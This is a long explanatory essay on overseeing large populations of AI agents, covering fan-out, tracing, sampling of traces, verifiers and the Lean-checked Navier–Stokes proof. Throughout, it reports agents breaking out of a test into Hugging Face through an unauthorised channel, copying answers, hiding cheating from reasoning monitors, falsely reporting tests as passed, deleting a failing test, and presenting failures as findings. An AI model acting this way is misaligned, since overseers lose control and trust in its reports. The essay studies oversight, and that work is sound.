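The standard test for two agents uses a matrix with their responses to the latest command in one column and to the previous command in the other. The system is controllable if the determinant is not zero. Here both rows are (b, ab), so the determinant is zero. If the agents respond differently, with a₁, b₁ and a₂, b₂, the determinant is b₁b₂(a₂ − a₁), and shared commands can separate them. For example, let a₁ = 1, a₂ = 0.5 and b₁ = b₂ = 1, with both agents starting at 0. The commands −2 and then 2 leave the first agent at 0 and the second at 1.

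Sending "work on refunds" to 500 identical workers has a similar effect, because it moves them all to refunds when the owner may have wanted only 50. But a command to language-model agents can contain a condition, such as "if your task involves gift cards, stop", so one message can separate workers whose tasks differ. A shared command can't do this in the linear system, even when the starting positions differ.

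Language models also choose their words partly at random, so identical copies can come to behave differently without any command. If 500 workers each had a 10% chance of switching to refunds, about 50 would switch, but the number would usually fall between 37 and 63. Agents that can communicate could arrange for exactly 50 to switch. No known equation predicts how an agent will respond to a sentence, so nobody can calculate in advance whether a series of messages will bring a population to a desired state. The modest practical lesson from the linear case is that a message meant to make agents do different things has to name a difference they can recognise, such as their task or a worker number.

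### How many agents one person can direct

Researchers who study human control of robots use a quantity called *fan-out*, the number of robots one person can manage:

fan-out = unattended time / attention time + 1

Suppose an agent runs for 60 minutes before it needs 5 minutes of attention. While it runs, a person can attend to 12 other agents, so the fan-out is 60/5 + 1 = 13. A population of 1,000 agents would need 1,000/13 people, or about 77.

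The formula assumes that the agents take turns perfectly. If running and attention times instead vary at random around the same averages (with an exponential distribution), a standard queueing calculation shows that the person is busy 85% of the time, yet an agent that needs attention waits about 12 minutes for it. Wang and colleagues give an example in which two coding agents pause for the same person at once, one of them to ask which time zone defines a business day. Switching between agents also takes time. If the person needs two minutes to recall what each agent was doing, attention takes 7 minutes, the fan-out falls to 9, and 1,000 agents need 112 people.

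The person may also save time by paying less attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that live oversight often demands more attention than users can give, and cites early evidence that people mostly supervise coding agents by quick, routine judgement. It adds that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. An average of 30 seconds per agent would raise the fan-out to 121, but much of that time might go to automatic approval.

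Fan-out counts only the attention that each agent needs separately, so it leaves out the gift-card decision, which the owner makes once for all of them. A hierarchy further reduces the attention the owner has to give. If every person or planner directs 13 others, the third level below the owner can hold 2,197 workers, although the owner's intent is reworded at each level. The owner then directs 13 planners and has little direct contact with the workers. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes the remaining problem as one of attention, because a supervisor with hundreds of agents has to decide which ones deserve scrutiny.

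### Whether people should run such populations at all

Davenport (2026) argues in *It's the Agents, Stupid!* that governments should outlaw large swarms of agents. Davenport, who co-wrote a book on AI agents, thinks people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten agents. The main evidence is a series of incidents involving OpenAI's agents. In the best known, about 1,200 agents under test were supposed to work separately but found a way to exchange 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

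The limit of ten is an estimate that no measurement supports, though it is close to the fan-out of 13 in the example above. The incident is serious evidence that a group can act in ways its owner neither planned nor noticed in time. It is weaker evidence for limiting the number of agents, because these agents also had an unauthorized channel and a way out of the test. A ban based on numbers would treat 1,000 isolated workers that convert one file each the same as 1,000 agents that plan together. It would also have stopped the team that proved Fermat's Last Theorem, even though a program checked every step.

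*The Dot and the Swarm* (Mollick, 2026) takes nearly the opposite view of what people have to do. Mollick, who teaches management, had expected people to need to design organisations for agents much as they do for employees, but now considers this a mistake. OpenAI's agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for 88 hours and sent each other about 2.7 million messages. The company set the goals, created a few groups and changed the direction once, while its coding agent Codex passed the best ideas between groups. The agents organised the rest themselves. When Mollick asked Codex for ideas for an article, it started three agents. When the request described three teams in a few sentences, it started thirteen.

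This is good evidence that agents can organise their own work, but Davenport's objection concerns oversight. Reading 2.7 million messages at ten seconds each would take 7,500 hours, so about 85 people would have to read without a break for the whole run. The change of direction shows that a company can redirect thousands of agents, though Mollick gives no figures for how quickly they responded or how many followed. This was also an easy case because the new goal was a precise mathematical problem. Mollick acknowledges that the agents that attacked Hugging Face organised themselves in the same way.

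*When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026), an essay in Noema, calls for as much investment in the rules and incentives that govern how agents interact as in the training of individual models. Bariach and Law imagine 100 fishing boats that receive a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the other ten return with a full catch. If nothing penalises the ten, fewer boats will turn back next time. Bariach and Law argue that well-behaved agents could likewise lose out to those that behave worse, and that individually aligned agents may not behave well as a group.

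Their main concern is agents with different owners, and the shop's workers don't compete for profit. But the idea also applies within one population. If the deployment service blocks unapproved deployments, the owner doesn't have to watch 500 workers for them. This answers part of Davenport's objection without limiting the number of workers, but it works only for harms that someone foresaw and could write a rule against.

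When agents have several owners, someone also has to decide who makes the rules. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) expects that a few platforms will tightly control their own agents and that nobody will be able to settle disputes between them. Baronchelli would prefer to divide the powers among several institutions. Baronchelli's proposed test is whether a person harmed by the combined actions of many agents can reach someone with the authority to put it right.

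Even a population with one owner may take directions from several people. In November, Mollick reported in *The Organizational AI Gap* that teams of two or three people with AI were completing projects that had previously taken months of work by dozens of people, and were getting in the way of other departments. AI companies have built systems in which one person directs many agents, but an organisation has to coordinate many people. In the shop, the accountant might tell the refunds planner to keep the old gift-card rules while the owner tells the checkout planner to change them. Even if every worker followed the correction it received, customers would find one rule when they pay and another when they ask for a refund.

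## Seeing what a large number of agents are doing

When the refunds workers keep the old gift-card rules and the checkout workers change them, no program reports an error. Someone can notice the conflict only by seeing what both groups are doing and which instruction each is acting on. The harness can record this, but the record soon becomes too long to read. Cursor's 10 million tool calls in a week, for example, come to about 17 a second.

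### Following an action back to the request

A trace consists of *spans*. Each span records one piece of work, such as a call to a model, with its name, start and end times, and other details. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for recording what software does, and its documentation *Traces* explains how spans fit together. All the spans of one request share a trace ID. Each span also has its own ID and, unless it is the first, the ID of its *parent*, the span it is part of. Programs pass these IDs along when they call each other, so the trace stays connected even if the agents run on different machines.

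OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds standard names for the work of AI agents. For example, "invoke_agent" marks a run of one agent, "chat" a call to a model, and "execute_tool" a tool call. In this invented trace from the shop, the planners have weakened the owner's ban on weekend changes. (Real IDs are long strings, and each span also has an end time.)

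| Span | Parent | Name | Start | Details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | invoke_workflow move-shop | Friday 17:00 | Requested by the owner |
| 2 | 1 | invoke_agent root-planner | Friday 17:00 | "Do not change live subscriptions before Monday" |
| 3 | 2 | invoke_agent subscriptions-planner | Friday 17:04 | "Avoid changes to live subscriptions before Monday" |
| 4 | 3 | invoke_agent worker-212 | Saturday 09:15 | "Take care with live subscriptions" |
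| 5 | 4 | chat model-a | Saturday 09:15 | 4,200 input tokens |
| 6 | 4 | execute_tool update-records | Saturday 09:16 | Changed 1,840 live records, no error |

To find out why live records changed on a Saturday, the owner can start at span 6 and follow the parent column up to the original request. The texts along the way show the ban getting weaker and then losing its date.

An ordinary trace would not contain all of this. The conventions have fields for the agent, its version and the conversation, but not for the person who authorised the work. *0033 observability*, from the developers of Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, proposes passing on the ID of the user who delegated authority along with the trace ID. Traces also omit the wording of tasks by default, for privacy reasons.

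Parent IDs can miss some influences too. A span has only one parent, so if a worker starts after two others have finished, the harness has to add *links* from its span to theirs. If a worker copies a rule from another worker's notes, the trace connects the two only if the harness records which files each agent reads.

The conventions are still in development, and *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* (Holloran, 2026) says that field names may change. Even so, OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* lists VS Code Copilot, Codex and Claude Code among the coding agents that can export records through OpenTelemetry. In October, Anthropic added trace export to its developer platform as a public beta (Smith, 2026, *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*).

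### What a total cannot show

In control theory, a system is *observable* if its outputs over time are enough to work out its internal state. Suppose two workers finish x₁ and x₂ tasks an hour, and a dashboard shows only the total:

y(t) = x₁(t) + x₂(t)

If each worker finishes 10 tasks, the dashboard shows 20. If the first has stalled and the second is doing double the work, the dashboard also shows 20. Watching for longer does not help if both rates change in the same way:

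x₁(t + 1) = a x₁(t)

x₂(t + 1) = a x₂(t)

The next total is then a times the current one, however the workers split the tasks. The standard test for observability uses a matrix of each worker's weight in the two totals. The first row is (1, 1) for the current total, and the second is (a, a) for the next. The determinant is a − a = 0, so the system is not observable.

If the two rates change by different factors, a₁ and a₂, the determinant is a₂ − a₁ and two readings are enough. For example, with a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 0.5, a total that falls from 20 to 15 means that each worker started at 10, and a total that falls from 20 to 10 means that the first worker had already stalled. Nobody knows such factors for language-model agents, so the practical remedy is to count each worker's tasks separately. Even then, a count of 20 finished tasks could mean that a worker did 10 tasks twice.

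A good way to choose what to record is to list the situations that someone will need to tell apart, then check that any two of them differ in at least one recorded item.

| Situations to tell apart | What to record |
|---|---|
| One worker has stalled, or both are working | The number of tasks each worker finishes |
| A worker did 20 tasks once, or 10 tasks twice | The ID of each task |
| A planner dropped a limit, or a worker ignored it | The text of each task as the worker received it |
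| A worker had read the gift-card decision, or had not | The version of the specification it last read |
| A worker ran the tests, or only reported running them | The test program's own log |

### Counts and alerts

Counting is the easiest way to reduce a log to something a person can read, because an ordinary program can do it. The program can also send an alert when a count, such as the number of failed payments, crosses a threshold.

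Lin had the Cursor harness log every message, action and command output with a timestamp, so people could replay a run. Serious problems usually appeared many times, across many agents. In one design, so many agents ran the same command to restore files that they got in each other's way. Counting commands can reveal a problem like this.

Token counts from different companies' models may not be comparable. As Holloran explains, OpenAI's figure for prompt tokens includes text that the company has cached from earlier calls, while Anthropic's figure for input tokens leaves it out. If 9,000 tokens of a 10,000-token prompt come from the cache, a dashboard that copies the raw figures will show 10,000 tokens for OpenAI and 1,000 for Anthropic.

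Error counts also miss failures that produce no error. *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath et al., 2026) studied an agent's answers to expert-level exam questions. In 94 of the 112 runs where the agent used Python and got the answer wrong, the code ran without errors but implemented the wrong mathematical model. The agent cross-checked its work in 19 runs, but none of these checks caught the mistake, because they tested whether the calculation was consistent, not whether it was the right one.

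### Summaries from the planners

Cursor's handoffs pass information up to planners with a wider view of the project, which gives the owner a summary with little extra work. If every planner condenses 13 pages into one, three levels of planners reduce 2,197 pages to one.

That much compression hides rare events. "498 of 500 tasks succeeded" may be true, but it leaves out that both failures affect the monthly renewals. A worker's doubt may also be weakened as it is reported upward, much as limits are weakened when instructions are passed down.

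Summaries can also pass on false reports. *TraceDance* (2026) collected about 250,000 real sessions of Claude Code and another agent, OpenClaw, and built tests for 28 recurring kinds of undesirable behaviour. Five of these behaviours concern the agent's claims, such as reporting that tests passed when none had run. A planner that sees only the handoff cannot detect a false report like this.

The harness could reduce these losses by copying failures, departures from the task and open questions unchanged to the top, with the ID of the span each came from. The owner could then read one page and open the traces behind anything worrying.

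### Grouping similar steps

Clustering sorts the steps in the traces without anyone deciding in advance what to look for. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a system meant to handle millions of steps. It turns each step into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A standard algorithm then groups similar embeddings, and a language model reads a small sample from each group and names the group. Engineers can also define groups in other ways, which differ in cost.

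| How the system assigns a step to a group | Cost per step | Share of steps it can assign |
|---|---|---|
| By how close its embedding is to others | Low, paid once | All |
| By matching a text pattern, such as an error message | None | Some |
| With a *decision model*, which picks from fixed options without writing text | Medium | All |
| With an ordinary language model | High | All |

Grouping the steps also lets a program compare their order. If most workers in the shop go from "convert records" to "run tests" to "report", the program can list the ones that went straight from converting to reporting. But long blocks of code can distort Taxi's groups, and groups that fitted last month's behaviour may not fit this month's. Taxi also doesn't yet support multi-agent systems without extra work, which limits its use for following a request through several planners.

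Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, use clustering to look for misbehaviour that nobody has defined. A model summarises the purpose of each tool call, and software places the summaries on a map, with similar ones close together. It then compares groups of runs, such as different models on the same tasks. For group g at point p on the map, it calculates

Δ(p) = f_g(p) − average of f(p) over the other groups

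where f is the density of a group's actions around that point. A person then reads a few examples from the areas where Δ is high.

Zhong and colleagues found a fault in Commit0, a test in which agents rewrite code removed from a project. The original code was still in the project's history, and some agents copied it. After the test's maintainers removed the history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. The next table gives the average number of actions a reviewer would read before reaching the first confirmed misbehaviour in this test and two others with known exploits.

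| Test | With Hodoscope | In random order |
|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 1 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench, whose tasks agents can pass only by cheating | 4 | 91 |
| SWE-bench, with a history that contained the answers | 3 | 29 |

These figures cover only the first example of one kind of misbehaviour, in tests that had a suitable comparison group. If all 500 workers in the shop misread the request in the same way, no group differs from the rest and Δ stays near zero. Comparing them with an earlier run or a different model might help, if that run or model did not make the same mistake.

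### Models that read traces

A language model can also read traces and answer questions about them, such as "Did any worker change live subscriptions?" Lin used Cursor's agent to search the logs and compare them with the prompts.

A model may see the relevant action and not recognise it as a problem. Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent that was looking up the answer in a project's history, and Claude called this "a routine investigation step". It recognised the exploit only after reading a report of the issue. Models have also had difficulty locating errors. The best score on a 2025 benchmark that Manglik and colleagues cite was only 11%.

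The Insights Generator system looks for patterns across many traces. Agents called scouts read a sample and suggest hypotheses, such as "runs that skip the tests fail more often". Other agents, called investigators, each test one hypothesis on every trace. The final report contains only the confirmed findings, with a count and the IDs of supporting traces.

To test whether the reports were useful, Manglik and colleagues gave them to professional engineers, who had 90 minutes to improve the harness of a spreadsheet agent. The original harness solved 27.0% of the held-out tasks. Six engineers with an Insights Generator report raised this to 57.4% on average, and six with a report from a simpler system raised it to 43.2%. The simpler system also used several agents, but they returned short summaries and did not test each finding on every trace.

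The advantage nearly disappeared on longer professional tasks, where the original harness solved 19.4%, the harnesses improved with Insights Generator solved 20.5%, and the others solved 18.4%. When experts rated individual findings from the two spreadsheet reports, the scores were almost equal, though the simpler system scored slightly higher on correctness. Every engineer in a group received the same report, and another report from the same system might have been better or worse.

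An analysis with Insights Generator took 48 minutes and cost about $44 on average, but about $174 on the longer tasks. Analyzing what appear to be 250 traces from the exam questions cost $71, or about 28 cents per trace. The same analysis cost $18 with GLM-5.3 Flash, a cheaper open-weight model.

Even a low price per trace adds up in a large population. If each of Cursor's 10 million tool calls left 2,500 tokens of text, reading everything once with a model that costs $1 per million tokens would cost $25,000. It is usually cheaper to narrow the log down with counts and clusters first, then have a model or a person read a sample.

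### How many traces to read

Suppose a share p of the traces show some behaviour. The chance that n random traces include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one trace that shows a behaviour, someone has to read at least n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) randomly chosen traces, where p is the share of traces that show it. That is 299 traces if p is 1% and 2,995 if p is 0.1%. These numbers are nearly the same whether the log has 100,000 traces or 10 million. Fewer are enough in a small population. If five of 500 workers show the behaviour, reading 225 traces gives a 95% chance of finding at least one.

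A clean sample doesn't prove that the behaviour is absent. After 299 clean tool calls from Cursor's run, the log could still contain nearly 100,000 bad ones. A reviewer who notices the behaviour only half the time would need to sample 598 calls for the same assurance.

The formula holds only if a single trace is enough to reveal the behaviour, which may not be true when agents cooperate. Suppose 1,000 agents work in 100 groups of ten. In one group, an agent copies customers' addresses into a shared file for a harmless-looking report, and another uploads the file to an outside site, describing it as a backup. Neither trace looks alarming alone. A random sample of 299 traces has a 97% chance of including at least one agent from this group, but only a 9% chance of including both of these agents.

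Reading whole groups keeps the two traces together, but 30 complete groups come to 300 traces and have only a 30% chance of including the right group. This sample is much less likely to include any member of the group than 299 random traces are, for the same reason that 500 agents with correlated errors are equivalent to only a few independent ones.

Sampling by group works best when every member shows the behaviour, for example because their planner dropped the same limit. Reading one trace from each of the 100 groups is then certain to reveal it, with a third of the reading. For the stolen addresses, it is better to sample by communication link, which means choosing a message or shared file and reading the traces at both ends. The harness can put unusual links first. Cursor's workers are not supposed to communicate, so any file that passes directly between two of them is worth checking.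 Sampling by link covers only the channels that the harness records, and OpenAI's agents found another one before they attacked Hugging Face.

### Whether an agent's reasoning shows its aim

Traces may include the reasoning an agent wrote before it acted, but this reasoning is not always a complete statement of its aim. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models disclose what influences their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by adding hints to exam questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

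Written reasoning is still useful to a monitor. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in the same year that a monitoring model caught much more cheating by a coding agent when it could read the agent's reasoning as well as its actions. But when they trained the agent to avoid reasoning that revealed cheating, it learned to hide its intention and continued to cheat. These results come from older models, and the rates for current models may be quite different.

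An agent can also be more honest in its reasoning than in its final report. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

An admission in a worker's reasoning is much stronger evidence that its aim is wrong than clean reasoning is that its aim is right. Suppose 1% of workers pursue the wrong aim, a quarter of those reveal it in their reasoning, and one in 1,000 of the other workers writes something that looks similar. An apparent admission then raises the chance that a worker's aim is wrong from 1% to about 72%, while clean reasoning lowers it only to about 0.75%.

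Honest misreadings should be easier to find in an agent's stated reasoning than cheating, since the agent has nothing to hide. A worker in the shop that thinks it should convert every record at once will probably say so. Finding such misreadings may be the best use of stated reasoning for checking intent, because a reviewer can compare the worker's account of its task with the owner's brief before the worker changes anything.

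It is easier to establish what an agent did from evidence the agent didn't produce. *AgentSpy* (2026) runs an agent in an isolated environment and records the system calls and network traffic of every program it starts. Among runs that passed all their tests, it found unrelated activity in 18%. In 7%, the agent had read the files used for grading, and in 17% it reached the result without using the written guidance for the task. The recording added no significant overhead. It can show that a worker opened the customer file but not why, so the worker's stated reasons are still worth reading.

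### Privacy and storage

A full trace of the shop's move would contain customers' names, addresses and orders. OpenTelemetry warns that recorded messages are likely to include personal data, and its conventions leave prompts, replies and tool arguments out of the trace unless a developer chooses to record them. Holloran adds that a company's tracing service probably has looser access controls than its database.

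With the default settings, however, the owner can see that worker 212 called a tool on Saturday but not what its task was or which records it changed. One compromise is to keep the text of every task and handoff, which seldom needs customers' details, and replace names in tool results with codes. The harness could store the complete text separately, where few people can open it, and put only a reference in the trace.

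Storing text costs much less than reading it. If each of the 10 million tool calls added 10 kilobytes to the log, the log would take up 100 gigabytes and cost about $2 a month to store at 2 cents per gigabyte. Recording the full input of every model call costs more, because an agent's harness typically sends the whole conversation again with each call. If an agent makes 100 calls and each adds the same amount of text, the log stores about 50 times as much text as the conversation contains. Saving each message once and referring to it afterwards avoids this duplication.

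Deleting traces early protects customers and saves a little money, but some mistakes take weeks to appear. If the shop keeps its traces for 14 days and a task causes the monthly renewals to fail three weeks later, nobody will be able to follow the failure back to that task.

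## Checking the finished work against the intent

Traces can help the shop's owner find out why the renewals failed, but the owner would much rather find the fault before any customer does, which requires checking the finished work. People mostly use tests, verifier agents, human review or formal proof, and each of these can pass work that the owner would reject.

| Check | What a pass means | What it can miss | In the shop |
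|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | The program gave the expected result in the cases someone tried | Every other case, and expected results that are wrong themselves | All checkout tests pass, but none covers renewals |
| Verifier agent | A model found no fault | Faults it doesn't recognise, and misreadings it shares with the worker | It reads "take care with live subscriptions" and approves a conversion on Saturday |
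| Human review | A person found the work acceptable | Whatever the person didn't open or didn't understand | The owner likes the new page but never sees the refund code |
| Formal proof | The work meets a formal statement in every case | Whatever the statement leaves out or gets wrong | Each order provably produces one charge, possibly for the wrong amount |

Tests, proofs and most verifier agents only do verification, which checks work against the specification, so they pass work that follows a mistaken specification. Validation checks work against what the owner intended, so it needs the owner, who would take 83 hours to review the output of 500 workers at ten minutes per worker. It makes sense to run the automated checks first and save the owner's time for questions that no program or model can answer.

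### Verifier agents

Google's *Swarm (/swarm)* documents a preview feature of its coding tool Antigravity. Named agents split a task, work in parallel and coordinate on a shared message board, and a verifier checks their work.

A verifier's usefulness depends on what it sees. If it reads the agents' message board, it can notice when two agents have made conflicting plans. But it also learns the task as the agents understand it, so without the owner's original brief, it may adopt a misreading they share.

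How well a verifier can check work also depends on whether it has tools. *SCOUT* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, compares verifiers that use tools with judges that only read the record of a run. A judge that reads "all tests passed" has to trust the worker's report, whereas a verifier with tools can run the tests. But a verifier with tools needs access to the system itself, so *SCOUT* had to run the agent afresh for each one, while the judges could all read the same recorded runs.

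Suppose workers finish 1,000 tasks and get 50 of them wrong. A verifier that catches 80% of the bad results and rejects 5% of the good ones lets ten bad results through, which lowers their share of accepted work from 5% to 1.1%. It also sends back about 48 good results along with the 40 bad ones, so more than half of its rejections are mistaken. Workers that try to fix good results may break them.

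A second verifier that errs independently would cut the ten remaining mistakes to two. Copies of one model overlap more than that. Let b be the share of mistakes that no copy can recognise, and m the chance that one copy misses a mistake it could have recognised. The share that k copies all miss is

b + (1 − b)mᵏ

If b is 10% and one copy misses 20% of all mistakes, m is 1/9.

| Verifiers | Missed if they err independently | Missed if 10% of mistakes are invisible to all |
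|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10% |

After two copies of a verifier have checked the work, a test or a few minutes of the owner's review is likely to find more problems than another copy would. Requiring more verifiers to approve also increases false alarms. If five must all approve and each independently rejects 5% of good work, together they reject about 23% of it.

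### Correct parts and a wrong whole

If the move consists of 1,000 independent parts, each right 99.9% of the time, the chance that all of them are right is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If a verifier finds 80% of the mistakes and the workers repair them, the chance rises to 82%.

This calculation assumes that correct parts work correctly together. Suppose one worker builds a checkout page that resends a payment request if it gets no answer within ten seconds. Another builds a payment service that creates one charge for every request. The first worker tests that the page handles a lost connection, and the second tests that a single request never produces two charges. All the tests pass, but when the service takes more than ten seconds to answer, the page sends a second request and the customer is charged twice.

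Engineers can look for such conflicts by listing what each part assumes and what it guarantees. The checkout page guarantees one charge per order, assuming that the payment service ignores repeated requests. The payment service guarantees one charge per request, which doesn't meet that assumption. A program can compare the two lists and find the mismatch, but only if the workers wrote their assumptions down, and they often don't notice they are making them.

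Connections can outnumber parts. If each of the 1,000 parts exchanges data with four others, there are 2,000 connections. If each part and each connection has a 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%.

Some faults don't belong to any one connection. If six workers each email subscribers about the move, every email may be fine on its own, but each subscriber gets six. Dantas and colleagues warn that the effects of an agent's plans can likewise be "individually plausible yet collectively catastrophic".

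Finding these faults requires testing the whole system. The shop could run its new system on a copy of the data, place an order, refund an old one, set the clock forward a month, and compare total charges with total orders. Changing the clock would reveal the broken renewals weeks before a subscriber noticed them.

If this test fails after 1,000 changes, the harness can run it on the version halfway through and keep halving the range, which finds the change that broke it in about ten runs. This works only if the test can run on every version, which is a problem for a project that tolerates errors along the way, as Cursor's did. When two changes conflict, halving finds the later one even if the mistake was in the earlier one, so the wrong worker may be blamed.

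Formal proofs fit together much better. A proved statement is exact, and a proof checker checks both its proof and every use of it. So the agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem could work on separate statements without one agent relying on something slightly different from what another had proved.

### The Navier–Stokes run

OpenAI benefited from the same property in September 2026 with about ten times as many agents. The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids. For a fluid of constant density, with velocity u, pressure p (divided by the density), viscosity ν and outside force f, they are

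∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f

∇·u = 0

The left side of the first equation is the fluid's acceleration, and the right side contains the effects of pressure, internal friction and the outside force. The second equation means the fluid cannot be compressed. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smooth can develop a *singularity*, a point where its speed grows without limit in a finite time.

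In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a proof of any one of four statements about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. Statement A is that smooth flows stay smooth in infinite space, and B is that they stay smooth in space that repeats like a tiling. C and D are that a flow can break down in the first and second of those settings, respectively.

On 1 September, OpenAI heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Clay Institute's Millennium Prize problems. Its researchers set agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and some easier questions. They assigned A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others, so agents worked on both possible answers. Agents could send messages within their group, run code and read a stored copy of the internet.

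One of the easier questions was about the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to prove that an Euler flow can break down without an outside force. OpenAI's researchers then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising problem, moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems, and gave those agents the Euler result. They encouraged groups to try different approaches, used Codex to combine the best ideas from each group, and switched the agents to a newer version of the model during the run.

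A group of about 10,000 agents working from such a summary found the proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first launch. The proof describes a vortex that spirals inwards, stretches and speeds up. The terms in the equation grow without limit but cancel so precisely that the outside force stays smooth. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a program can check every step, and to verify it.

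The agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens while solving the Navier–Stokes problem, or about 13 million per agent. OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison calculated that the whole effort's 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. At that price, the Navier–Stokes share would be $6.5 million, but OpenAI used a different model, whose costs are unknown.

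People therefore chose the problems, split them into versions, decided where to concentrate the agents and arranged for groups to share ideas. They also had the great advantage that other people had written down the target 26 years earlier.

### What the proof checker settled

Lean's result depends only on the statement and the proof, not on how an agent found each step. An agent that wanted to deceive the checker would still need every step to be valid. Nobody had to read 2.7 million messages to find out whether the proof was right. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

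People still have to trust the checking program and the basic axioms, and make sure the proof contains none of the placeholders Lean permits for missing steps. These requirements don't grow with the number of agents.

OpenAI still needed to watch the agents, because a valid proof doesn't show that they behaved well while finding it. It kept them isolated and monitored, which was sensible so soon after other OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face.

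As with the misread Erdős problems, a valid proof can still answer the wrong question, and a small slip in the formal statement could be enough to cause this. For example, if the Lean statement failed to require a smooth outside force, agents could push the fluid with an infinite one, and Lean would accept their proof of a breakdown that nobody finds interesting.

People therefore have to compare each definition with the Clay Institute's wording. They can also test the definitions on simple cases, for example by proving that a fluid at rest with no force satisfies the formal equations. If they find an error, they can correct the statement and ask for a new proof. A reader commenting on Cook's (2026) blog post *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* points out that such revisions are much easier when proofs take less effort to produce.

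A result can match the official wording exactly and still leave out part of what people wanted to know. Statements A and B concern fluids with no outside force, while C and D allow one. OpenAI proved C and D, which solves the problem as the Clay Institute posed it. But mathematicians who cared mainly about fluids with no outside force still don't know whether those can break down.

The correctness of the proof also did not settle who deserved credit. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had spent almost a year on related problems with help from Claude and Codex. On 15 August they proved that the Euler equations can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid. Scientific American reports that they had verified their proof in Lean as well.

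Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI started working on Navier–Stokes after learning of the pair's work, and asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on their Codex sessions, which contained all their drafts. According to Buckmaster's statement, quoted by Willison, OpenAI replied that the model did not look up user data but did not answer the question about training.

OpenAI confirms in its published account that a rumour about the pair prompted its effort, and acknowledges that they were first to a result on the Euler equations with a force. It denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before publication, and notes that its own Euler result differs because it involves no force. But it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

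A proof checker can't help with this, because the dispute is about who knew what and when, and what went into the model. Answering those questions would take dated prompts and records of the training data.

### Work with no exact criterion

Most work has no equivalent of Lean. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and grades the results by the standards it applies to employees. In October it gave six models 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average.

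*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) counts a score of 65% as a failure because a manager would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision. A simple calculation supports this. If a task has ten criteria and a model has an independent 65% chance of meeting each one, it meets all ten only 1.3% of the time. At 82% per criterion, that rises to about 14%.

Some of the failures would be hard to notice from the finished report. In a small experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failed runs as an important finding about the models. A verifier that read only the report would see a clear result supported by data.

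*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six newer models Epoch tested in November met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of many benchmarks. A high benchmark score is therefore a poor guide to which model will do acceptable work on tasks like these.

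The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. This is a serious problem for a population in which one copy of a model writes the drafts and another picks the best. The second copy may choose whatever looks most like its own writing, and adding more drafts would give it more writing of that kind to choose from. A different model might judge more fairly, but it could have its own preferences.

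Judging AI work by clients' standards produces similar results. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a test in which people compare AI work on freelance projects with a paid professional's. Claude Fable 5, an older model than those in Epoch's tests, matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of the projects, roughly double the 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8. The share is therefore rising quickly, but from a low level.

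Epoch now partly automates one task, making basic charts, and has removed it from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. The models generally did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones.

The shop can use this by separating the parts of a wish that programs can check exactly from the parts that need the owner's judgment. For "subscribers should not notice the move", programs can check that every renewal succeeds and that nobody has to re-enter a card. The owner can judge the tone of the emails by reading three templates instead of 2,000 messages.

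### Passing a check without doing the work

When a program decides whether work is acceptable, an agent can sometimes satisfy the program and neglect the task. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. It takes several forms:

- The agent changes the check. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, describes an agent that had to convert a set of tests. It deleted one that it couldn't get to work and reported the tests as converted.
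- The agent finds the answer instead of working it out. On security exercises, models have searched the web for published solutions and read the files that contained the answers.
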